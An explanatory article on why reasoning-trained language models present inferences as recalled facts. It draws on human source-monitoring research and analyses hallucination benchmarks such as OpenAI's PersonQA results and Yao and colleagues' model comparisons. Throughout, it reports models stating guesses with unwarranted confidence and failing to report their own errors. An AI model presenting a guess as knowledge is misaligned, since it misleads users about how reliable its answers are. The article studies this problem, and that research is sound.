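# Why reasoning-trained language models confuse inference with recall, and how to measure it

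## What does it mean for a model to confuse inference with recall?

Suppose a user asks a language model where a little-known chemist was born. The model's training text included a page about her career that named the University of Leeds as her first university but didn't say where she was born. The model answers, "Her birthplace is Leeds." The guess is reasonable, since many people study near home, and it may be right. But the answer has the same form and tone as "The capital of France is Paris", so the user cannot tell that the model inferred the chemist's birthplace but learned France's capital from thousands of documents.

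Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging whether a piece of mental content came from perception, hearsay, inference or imagination. People often mistake something they worked out for something they remember. Language models make what looks like a similar mistake, and the concern is greatest for models trained to reason at length before they answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing evidence that these models make things up more often, and an ongoing dispute over whether this holds for models that went through the full training process.

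Real cases look much like the chemist's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The correct year is 2001.

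### Weights, context and chain of thought

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit a large body of text. The weights contain no list of sentences and no record of which document each fact came from. A fact is "in" them only in the sense that the model will produce it under the right prompt.

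The context is the material a model can draw on while it answers, apart from what is stored in its weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes in it the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, tool results and the output the model is currently writing. Some models allow a context of up to a million tokens, the word-pieces that models process and generate. The context grows with every turn of a conversation, while the weights stay fixed.

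A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before its final answer. Users of earlier models could get one by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). Reasoning-trained models write one without being asked. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

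Each sentence in a chain of thought joins the context as soon as the model has written it, and the model then reads it just as it reads the user's question. This matters for source monitoring because a guess in the third line ("she studied in Leeds, so probably she is from there") can return in the thirtieth as a premise, without the "probably". Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that invented facts in the middle of a chain make a false final answer more likely.

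### How reasoning training works

Reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models in their training; Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between the two. In the dominant training method, the model first learns to imitate worked examples that include a chain of thought. It then practises on problems with checkable answers through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well more probable.

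The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental model, R1-Zero, it skipped the examples and went straight to practice. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, a simple program compared the final answer with the correct one; for code, it ran the attempt against test cases. Each attempt $i$ then got a score relative to the rest of its group of $G$ attempts:

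$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Say a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The correct ones then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and training makes the text of the former more probable and that of the latter less. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

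DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing in the training checked what the reasoning contained. The alternative, process reward, scores each step of the reasoning.

R1 itself went through more stages of training. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of example chains, then ran reinforcement learning and filtered the resulting model's output into a new set of training examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts that set at about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. Other developers use different sequences. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) learns from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and then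 through reinforcement learning.

Many developers take their example chains from existing models. Training a model to imitate text written by a stronger one is called distillation, and DeepSeek used it to train small reasoning models on R1's output. Distillation can interfere with source monitoring. If the teacher writes "I remember that..." about a fact stored in its weights, the student may learn to write the same words about facts that its own weights don't store.

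Reasoning training mostly uses questions whose answers can be worked out, but a fact such as a birthplace has to be recalled. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the reasoning used to recall a stored fact from the kind this training usually exercises, and treats whatever reasoning retrieves the fact as the right reasoning, whether or not it is deductive.

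### Where a claim can come from

A claim in a model's answer has one of three origins.

1. The context. The model read the claim in the user's message, a document or the result of a tool.
2. A fact stated in training. Some training text stated it and the weights encode it. Producing it from there is recall.
3. The moment of answering. The model derives the claim from other content, or guesses it. This is inference, and the word covers a sound deduction as well as a wild guess.

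Source confusion means assigning a claim to the wrong origin. The Leeds answer is an inference presented as recall, which is the kind of confusion that matters most here. Recall presented as inference also counts, as when a model outputs "probably Leeds, judging by her university" although its training text stated the birthplace.

A claim that follows a chain of thought may be either recalled or inferred. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) illustrates this with the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may have this fact in its weights but produce it only after writing a few lines about the band's early days, which is still recall. Another model may lack the fact but recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous club there in the 1990s that hosted early gigs by emerging bands. From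 these premises, it infers that the first gig was probably at the Boardwalk. Both models give the same answer, and their chains of thought could look much alike.

To find out whether a model encodes a fact, Calderon and colleagues put it back in the situation in which it probably learned the fact. They give it, for example, the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before the name of the bassist, and let it continue. They also ask for the name directly after the same passage. Each task gets eight responses and a grade

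$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ counts the correct responses and $i_q$ the incorrect ones. If either task scores above 0.5, the fact counts as encoded. They switch the chain of thought off for this measurement, because with it on, a correct answer might come from inference. Facts that fail the test and that the model nevertheless gets right once it may think form a category of their own, "inference without encoding", which they call less reliable than the others.

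The test is a good working definition, but it has two gaps. Both tasks may fail to detect a fact the model has encoded, as the test's designers acknowledge. A model that has encoded a fact may also have guessed it on a given occasion, so encoding is necessary for recall but doesn't prove that recall took place. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in distinguishing recall from use of the context. When a document in the context overlaps with the training text, the model can write the same sentence from either source, and the sentence won't show which one it used. Whether the network's internal activity shows this is a separate, empirical question.

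### Why source confusion is not the same as error

A person who states a birthplace without qualification implies that they learned it somewhere, because a birthplace doesn't follow from other facts. The Leeds answer therefore implied recall, even though it didn't label its origin. Some other flat statements don't carry this implication. For example, nobody who reads that 17 × 23 is 391 assumes that the writer remembered it. Kalai's birthday question made the implication explicit. It included an instruction to reply only if the model knew, so giving any date amounted to a claim of knowledge.

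Under that convention, whether an answer is true doesn't determine whether it is labelled correctly. In each cell below, the model answers "Her birthplace is Leeds".

| | Origin labelled rightly | Origin labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | Training text gave Leeds, correctly, and the model recalls it. | The model guesses Leeds from her university and happens to be right. |
| **Claim false** | A training page gave Leeds by mistake, and the model recalls it faithfully. | The model guesses Leeds from her university and is wrong. |

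Someone with a reliable biography of the chemist can check whether the answer is correct (the rows), but not whether the model has presented a guess as a memory (the columns). A lucky guess stated as memory is still a source confusion, while a falsehood that the model did recall is only a factual error. If the model had said "I'd guess Leeds", the answer would belong in the left column whether or not it was true. The lucky guess matters because the same procedure, applied to the next ten chemists, will put several of them in the wrong city with the same confidence.

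The term "hallucination" doesn't match the rows or the columns exactly. Here it means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, a deliberately broad definition because researchers define the term differently. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which puts it in the bottom row. They note that their mathematical results also cover a rival definition, text not grounded in the training data or the prompt, because they assume that the training text has no errors, which leaves the bottom-left cell empty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) limits the term to confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count.

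*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in the way that comes closest to the columns. It counts a statement as a hallucination if it disagrees with what the model had access to, in training or in its context, and it measures truth separately. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. A model that praises the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is hallucinating. So is a model that reads a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and, when asked where they took place according to the document, answers Paris, which is true but comes from the wrong source. The definition leaves out how the model presents a claim, which determines whether there is a source confusion.

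### Three failures behind a wrong label

When a model states a guess as a memory, the cause may be any of three things, and each needs a different remedy.

The model may be unable to tell whether it recalled a claim or inferred it, which we can call a discrimination failure. Either nothing in the network differs reliably between a recalled birthplace and a guessed one, or the model can't use the difference. Yona and colleagues conjecture a related deficit, that models lack the power to separate their true answers from their false ones. They review studies that measured how often a model's confidence ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and find that most results for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation at 0.71, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by staying silent when unsure also withholds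 52% of its correct answers. Confidence that matches accuracy on average doesn't solve this problem. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right. The table shows why these figures, which concern truth, can't simply stand in for measures of origin. A model might separate recalled claims from guessed ones well and still fail to spot the falsehoods it recalls.

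A model may also be able to tell inference from recall but not say which it is doing. In this reporting failure, the network represents the difference in a usable form, but the wording doesn't reflect it, perhaps because training favoured unqualified answers. The remedy would be to change what training rewards. Yona and colleagues consider that kind of honesty feasible in principle, since a model can match its words to its internal state without knowing the truth. They also cite an experiment that suggests the internal difference may be missing. Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate violations, but the models did not learn to confess to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that a model cannot report an error it does not represent. That is plausible, but the models may only have needed training on the relevant cases, so the result does not rule out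 a reporting failure.

Finally, a model may confuse inference with recall because it no longer has the record of its reasoning. Suppose the chain of thought contained the line "I don't know her birthplace, I'll go with Leeds", and the user asks in the next turn whether the model knew or guessed. If the chain is still in the context, the model can read there that it guessed. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified with 100% accuracy the words they had produced themselves while those words were still in the context. If the chain has gone, only the answer remains, and it gives Leeds with no sign of doubt.

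How often that happens depends on the product and its settings. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 conversations in which questions and answers carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning does not, although it advises developers to pass reasoning back when the model is using tools. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, describes in *ReasoningContext* a setting for GPT-5.6 and later that controls whether reasoning from earlier turns is available. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes Claude models that keep earlier reasoning if the developer's program sends it back. Switching models can still remove it. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the system leaves it out. The reasoning is available again when the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, so the same question about Leeds could get a different answer from one turn to the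 next.

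## How do people come to mistake inferences for memories?

A model that has lost its chain of thought still has its answer but no record of how it got there. People are often in the same position. Someone who remembers keys on a shelf may have seen them there or only thought about seeing them, and the mental picture can be the same either way.

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an account of how people tell such cases apart. They used the term "reality monitoring" for distinguishing what came from outside from what one produced oneself. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay widened the account into the source monitoring framework, which covers any origin a memory might have, such as which of two friends told a story.

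### How people judge where a memory came from

According to the framework, memories don't normally carry a label that gives their origin. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* says that people judge the origin as they remember, using the features that come to mind and their beliefs about what each kind of memory is usually like. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists four kinds of feature: context, such as place and time; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of the mental operations that went into the thought. For example, if someone remembers a news story as a voice with no pictures, it probably came from the radio.

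Memories of real events have more sensory and contextual detail on average, and memories of imagined events have more traces of mental work. But the two overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so even sensible judgments based on these features will sometimes be wrong.

Most of these judgements are quick, and people hardly notice making them. Sometimes people check a memory more slowly against other things they know. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory on recalling that Frank was out of town that week. This slower check takes effort, so people tend to save it for when a mistake would be serious.

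The quick judgement can be written as a small formula. Let $D$ be the amount of sensory and contextual detail in a memory and $O$ the amount of remembered mental work. The evidence that the memory came from outside is then

$$E = D - O$$

and the person says "I heard that" when $E$ is above some threshold $k$. The real judgement surely weighs more features than two, but the formula separates two things that are easy to mix up. Source discrimination is how well a judge's labels separate items of different origin, and here it depends on how far apart real and imagined memories lie on $E$. The response criterion is how much evidence the judge needs before giving a particular label, which here is $k$. Someone who lowers $k$ will accept more real memories and more imagined ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

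### Why effortless inferences pass for memories

Suppose a sentence that someone really heard scores $D = 6$ for detail and $O = 1$ for mental work, so $E = D - O = 5$. A conclusion that took a minute of hard thought scores $D = 3$ and $O = 6$, so $E = -3$. An inference the person made automatically while listening took almost no work, so $O = 1$. It also shares much of the detail of the scene they heard described, so $D = 5$ and $E = 4$. With a threshold of 3, the listener correctly rejects the hard-won conclusion but accepts the automatic inference as something they heard. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would fix this case, but the listener would then reject many real memories that have slightly faded. The numbers are invented, but the framework predicts that, other things being equal, the less work an inference takes, the more easily people mistake it for a memory.

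To test this directly, Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, showed 24 students halves of unfamiliar symmetrical shapes and asked them to imagine the missing half. The students rated the difficulty of imagining it from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), averaging 1.86 when the halves mirrored each other left to right and 2.50 when they did so top to bottom.

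Another 96 students then saw a mixture of whole shapes and half shapes. Some were told to imagine the missing halves, while a control group just rated how complex each shape looked. In a surprise test, the students saw only whole shapes and had to decide whether each had appeared earlier as a whole, as a half or not at all. With the easy left-right shapes, the students who had imagined the missing halves were worse than the control group at telling halves from wholes. With the harder top-bottom shapes, the two groups did equally well. The easy and hard shapes were the same drawings turned by 90 degrees, and all groups were about equally good at recognising shapes they had seen before, so the difference lay in judging origin. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that easier images may also be sharper, which would raise $D$ as well as lower $O$.

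Earlier results that they review also suggest that people have more trouble identifying the origin of mental images that form with little effort. People had more trouble identifying the origin of their real dreams, which arrive without effort, than of dreams they made up on purpose. Reality monitoring was about 95% accurate in a study where people saw and imagined drawings of common objects, but only 56% accurate in a study that used letters of the alphabet, which are easier to picture. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

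Inferences drawn from language are closer to the example of the chemist's birthplace. In 1973 Johnson, John Bransford and S. K. Solomon read people short descriptions and later tested which sentences they recognised. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remembered hearing that he broke it. After hearing that a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace, they might claim to have heard that he burned it. In a similar item, a man is pounding a nail, and listeners later accept a sentence in which he uses a hammer. People fill in the hammer as part of understanding the sentence, without having to stop and work it out.

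These inferences also add to something real, and Finke and colleagues expect memories that are partly perceived and partly generated to be especially easy to misattribute. The Leeds guess also builds on a fact, since the chemist did go to university there.

The mistakes also tend to run in one direction. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 people 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The participants either saw or heard the whole pair, or got only the first word and had to supply the second themselves. Later, they were more likely to mistake a word they had supplied for one they had been given than the reverse. One explanation is what researchers call the "it had to be you" effect. People believe they would remember having thought of something themselves, so when a memory comes with no trace of effort, they attribute it to an outside source.

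### Remembering a word that nobody said

In the best-known demonstration, Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six lists of 12 words aloud to 36 students at Rice University. People associate all the words on each list with one absent word. For "chair", the list began with table, sit, legs and seat. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words on the lists and 40% of the absent ones. They wrote down other wrong words for only 14% of the lists, so they weren't guessing wildly.

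The students then rated single words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old", where "old" meant the word had been on a list.

| Test word | Rated old | Rated "sure old" |
|---|---|---|
| Was on a list | 86% | 75% |
| Absent word that a list pointed to | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | near 0% |
| Unrelated | 2% | near 0% |

Roediger and McDermott chose lists that produced some of the highest error rates in James Deese's 1959 experiments, so 40% isn't a typical rate of false recall. The students in this first experiment had also written down many of the absent words before the recognition test, which may have made those words feel familiar. A second experiment used 24 longer lists, and for some of them participants took the recognition test without first trying to recall the words. False recall rose to 55%. On the recognition test, participants accepted 76% of the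 absent words and 72% of the words they had heard.

In the second experiment, participants also reported what recognizing each word felt like. They said "remember" if they could mentally relive hearing the word, and "know" if they were confident they had heard it but couldn't relive it. They often said "remember" about words that nobody had read out.

The source monitoring explanation is that "chair" came to mind while the students listened to the list, and they later mistook thinking of it for hearing it. Deese's data fit this well. The more readily a list's words made other people think of the absent word, the more often listeners recalled it (r = 0.87).

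Miller and Wolford (1999) raised a different possibility, that people lower their threshold for any word that fits the theme of a list. Roediger and McDermott's design couldn't rule this out because the theme words were never on the lists, so no one knew how participants would have treated them if they had been. Miller and Wolford reran the second experiment with extra lists in which the theme word replaced one of the related words. This design is better, but yes-or-no answers alone still can't distinguish a stronger illusion from a lower threshold. By the formula above, if "chair" gains two points of evidence because the list brought it to mind, the answers are the same as if the listener had lowered the threshold for "chair" by two points.

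### What changes when people are asked for the source

In the late 1980s, Lindsay and Johnson studied eyewitnesses who read misleading accounts of what they had seen. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes the experiments in detail. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half read an accurate text, and the rest read one that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. They then took a surprise memory test. Some answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, while others said whether it had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither.

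On the yes/no test, misled people claimed more often than the others to have seen objects that they had only read about. On the source test, this effect disappeared. Lindsay and Johnson got the same result when they reran the study with two changes. The new yes/no test asked what people "remember seeing", because some might have said yes while knowing that an object came from the text. The new source test left out the part of the instructions that might have worked as a warning.

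Both experiments tested people soon after they saw the picture. Nuest added a week's delay, and the source test still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people.

The source test gave people no new information about the picture. Whatever allowed them to attribute the objects to the right source must already have been in memory, and the yes/no question had failed to bring it out. In the terms used earlier for models, this looks like a reporting failure, not a discrimination failure. Asking about source doesn't always work, though. In other experiments, people misidentified the source of suggested details, and false memories can contain exactly the kind of detail that people look for in real ones. *Qualities of the Unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) quotes a witness who described a tape recorder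 that never existed as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna".

People also make the opposite mistake and take other people's ideas for their own. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), Stark, Perfect and Newstead had participants produce ideas in a creative task. The participants then imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter and listened again to a third quarter. Later they tried to recall only their own ideas, and then to come up with new ones.

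Perfect and Stark, in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, describe plagiarism in recall as dramatically more common after people improve an idea than after they imagine it or hear it again. Imagining an idea also gives it plenty of detail, so a stronger memory can't be the whole explanation. Improving an idea resembles inventing one, and people seem to take their memory of that work as a sign that the idea was theirs. Perfect and Stark also tested whether people claim improved ideas because the ideas have become personally relevant to them, and concluded that relevance wasn't the reason.

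Memories of actions go wrong in a similar way. In the experiments reported in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, people remembered performing actions they had only watched, and watching actions they had performed. The paper attributes these errors to features the two kinds of memory share, such as the body parts involved and the way they move.

### Rival explanations

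Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory explains many of the same errors without assuming that people lose track of a thought. It holds that people store two traces of an experience in parallel: a verbatim trace of its exact form and a gist trace of its meaning. "Chair" matches the gist of "table", "sit" and "legs", so it feels familiar on the test even if the listener never thought of it while hearing the list. Verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, so false memories that fit the gist should outlast true memories of exact wording. Delayed tests with word lists broadly support this prediction.

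Larry Jacoby's explanation is based on fluency, or ease of processing. Things we have met before are easier to read and think about, so people take ease as a sign of past experience, even when it has another cause. In 1989, Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse flashed a word on a screen just before the same word appeared in a recognition test. When the flash was too short to notice, people were more likely to say they had studied the word earlier. When they could see the flash, they became less likely to say so, presumably because they had another explanation for the ease.

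The three accounts disagree about when the mistake arises. The source monitoring account predicts that errors on the word lists depend on whether the absent word came to mind during study, and how much effort that took. In fuzzy-trace theory, a match in meaning is enough to cause the mistake, and its likelihood depends mostly on how much of the verbatim trace is left. The fluency account predicts that an experimenter can create the illusion during the test without changing the original memory, as Jacoby and Whitehouse did.

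None of these results refutes the source monitoring framework, but that is partly a weakness, because the framework can fit almost any finding after the fact. Researchers can treat fluency as one more cue and fading verbatim traces as lost detail, and they have many cues, weights and thresholds to adjust. The framework's best support comes from risky predictions made in advance, as with the rotated shapes.

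### From people to language models

Each cue that people use has a rough counterpart in a language model, but none of the matches is exact.

| What people go by | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory and contextual detail | Specifics that the model can add to the claim, such as dates and names | A model can invent specifics as smoothly as it recalls them |
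| Traces of mental work | The chain of thought, while it is in the context | The whole trace can disappear at once, where a person's would fade |
| Ease | The probability that the model gives its answer | An obvious guess can be as probable as a learned fact |
| Plausibility | Associations in the weights, such as between chemists and university towns | The same associations produced the guess |
| A slow check against other knowledge | More reasoning, or a search | More reasoning draws on the same weights, though a search does not |
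| The threshold for saying "I remember" | How strong a claim must be before the model states it flatly | Training largely sets it, and nobody can read it off directly |

Traces of mental work matter most for reasoning-trained models, because a long chain of thought is an unusually complete record of effort. If models used this record as people use their memory of effort, reasoning at length would, perhaps surprisingly, make inferences easier to recognise while the chain stayed in the context. The guesses most likely to be mistaken for recall would be those that took half a line and those whose chain had since been removed. As with the improved ideas, a model that recalls a birthplace and then spends ten lines checking it might later describe the fact as something it worked out.

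The greatest difference between people and models is that a model has no learning episode to look back on, because its weights keep no record of where a fact came from. A participant in Roediger and McDermott's experiment could try to recall the experimenter's voice. Nearly all the human experiments ask about such episodes, usually from the same hour or week, so their numbers don't carry over to models.

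However, people also judge sources without remembering the episode in which they learned something. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that people know unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned it. Similarly, most people couldn't say when they learned that Paris is the capital of France. A model's recall is closer to this kind of knowing than to remembering in Roediger and McDermott's sense.

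When people can't recall the episode in which they learned something, they infer its source from what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. People also guess according to how often each source has come up, as *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains. Researchers use multinomial models to separate such guesses from real memory of the source. These shortcuts work when the world is as expected, but they help little with the Leeds answer, because its plausibility was the reason for guessing it.

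Much ordinary human recall contains some inference, so it would also be wrong to compare models with an ideal of human memory as playback. In the 1930s Frederic Bartlett distinguished reproducing material by rote from reconstructing it, where people fill in missing parts as they remember. In a 1981 study, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books that weren't there, because offices usually have books. Recall and inference may not be clearly separable in models either. This is a good reason to define a model's recall by whether the fact was stated in the training data and is encoded in the weights, since an experimenter can try to check both without first settling what kind of process retrieves it.

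Comparing models with people can show what to vary in a test, though it doesn't justify conclusions about a model's inner life. Words such as "remember" and "monitor" suggest someone who inspects their memories and reports on them, but a model may write "I remember" only because people write it in similar places. An experimenter can change how much reasoning a guess takes, how plausible it is, whether the chain of thought is still there, and whether the question asks for a fact or for its origin. The human results suggest whether each change should make mislabeling more or less common, but models may not follow the same pattern. If models mislabel guesses just as often when the question asks for the origin, then Lindsay and Johnson's remedy works for people but not for models.

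## Do models trained to reason state more false things as fact?

Much of the worry that reasoning training makes false statements more common goes back to one table. OpenAI (2025) published it in April 2025 in the system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety test results. The table compares o3 and o4-mini with an older reasoning model, o1, on two sets of questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand questions with short factual answers.

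On PersonQA, o3 got 59% of the questions right, against 47% for o1, an older and less capable model. But o3 also hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice o1's rate of 16%. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more true claims and more false ones, and called for more research into the cause.

### Answering more often, or erring more per answer

That explanation covers only part of the change. Let $c$ be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and $h$ the share on which it hallucinates. The share it attempts, $a$, and the share of its attempts that are wrong, $e$, are then

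$$a = c + h, \qquad e = \frac{h}{c + h}$$

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Attempted | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 80% |

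The last two columns are correct only if OpenAI calculated both rates as shares of all questions. Although its description of the tests mentions accuracy "on attempted answers", the two rates can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63% on PersonQA.

o3 answered more of the PersonQA questions than o1 did, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. Either change alone would have raised the hallucination rate from 16% to about 23%, and together they raised it to 33%. On SimpleQA, the share of answers that were wrong rose only from 48% to 51%, and the main change was that o3 stopped declining questions.

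The higher error per answer on PersonQA may reflect o3's greater readiness to answer rather than a worse ability to separate knowledge from guesses. Suppose o3 had the same knowledge as o1 but declined fewer questions. Out of every hundred questions, it would then have given the same answers as o1 to the 63 that o1 attempted, with 47 right and 16 wrong. Its 29 additional answers would include 12 right and 17 wrong. So 41% of the additional answers would be correct, compared with 75% of the answers to questions o1 attempted. That is roughly what we'd expect if o1 declined the questions it was least sure of.

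A lower response criterion could therefore explain the whole change, but the totals also fit other explanations. For example, o3 may have known more than o1 but been worse at spotting its own guesses. Only question-by-question results could show whether it was.

Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred PersonQA questions. It was the better choice for a user only if a wrong answer did less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right one did good. On SimpleQA, it gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred, so the threshold is about 0.3.

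The table has a basic limitation as evidence about reasoning training, because o1 is also a reasoning model. OpenAI trained the whole series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so at most the figures show that one reasoning model fabricated more than another. They also count falsehoods, not source confusions, so a lucky guess by o3 counts as a success.

### Twelve models and their non-reasoning counterparts

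A better comparison is between a reasoning model and the same model before reasoning training, or with its reasoning switched off. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, came close to this with twelve publicly released models. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, whose makers chose them to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an easier set. They left out the Wikipedia passages that normally come with TriviaQA so that the models had to rely on their weights. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers.

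Four of the models had supervised training on example chains of thought, then reinforcement learning. Three had only reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The other five had only supervised training, in the form of distillation. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning training (or with reasoning off), then with it.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
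|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
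| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Supervised only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-distilled version | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-distilled version | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-distilled version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-distilled version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

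All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered five of the six scores, two of them by 20 points or more. Each distilled model's average over the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both kinds of training in sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either kind alone increases it.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they report only the share of correct answers, although the grader could also mark an answer as incorrect or not attempted. A model therefore scores the same for "I don't know" as for an invented answer. On this measure, o3 would count as an improvement over o1 on both of OpenAI's tests. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 6.7% with reasoning on, but its false answers could likewise have increased if it declined to answer less often.

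Hedging also has no effect on the grade under the grading instructions, which come from SimpleQA. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the grader should mark "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct. It should mark a hedged wrong answer as incorrect, just like a confident one, so a model would gain nothing by flagging its guesses.

The comparisons were also uneven. Three of the four fully trained models were compared with a chat model or with themselves with reasoning off, while most of the others were compared with base models, which have learned only to continue text. All the base models saw three worked examples first, after which a base model will nearly always answer the next question, where a chat model may decline. Base models would therefore get more answers right by luck, making them harder to outperform.

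GLM-4-Z1-32B is the exception, since it beat its base model. It answered only about 26 more questions correctly on SimpleQA, which could be chance, but about 480 more on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used released models and couldn't control for other differences in training. Li and Ng, and a group at Meta, avoided this problem by training models themselves.

### Loops, mismatches and a doubtful probe

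Yao and colleagues also describe two patterns in how the wrong answers arose. In flaw repetition, the model keeps trying approaches that look new but rest on the same faulty idea, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one reached in the chain of thought.

The judging model found flaw repetition in about 6% of the wrong outputs from the fully trained GLM-4-Z1-32B. The figure was 15–18% for DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, and 10–18% for a small distilled Qwen model. Mismatches were rarer, at 1% for GLM, 4–5% for DeepMath-Zero and 1–2% for the distilled model. The two patterns may help explain why the models with incomplete training did worse, but even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the wrong outputs showed neither.

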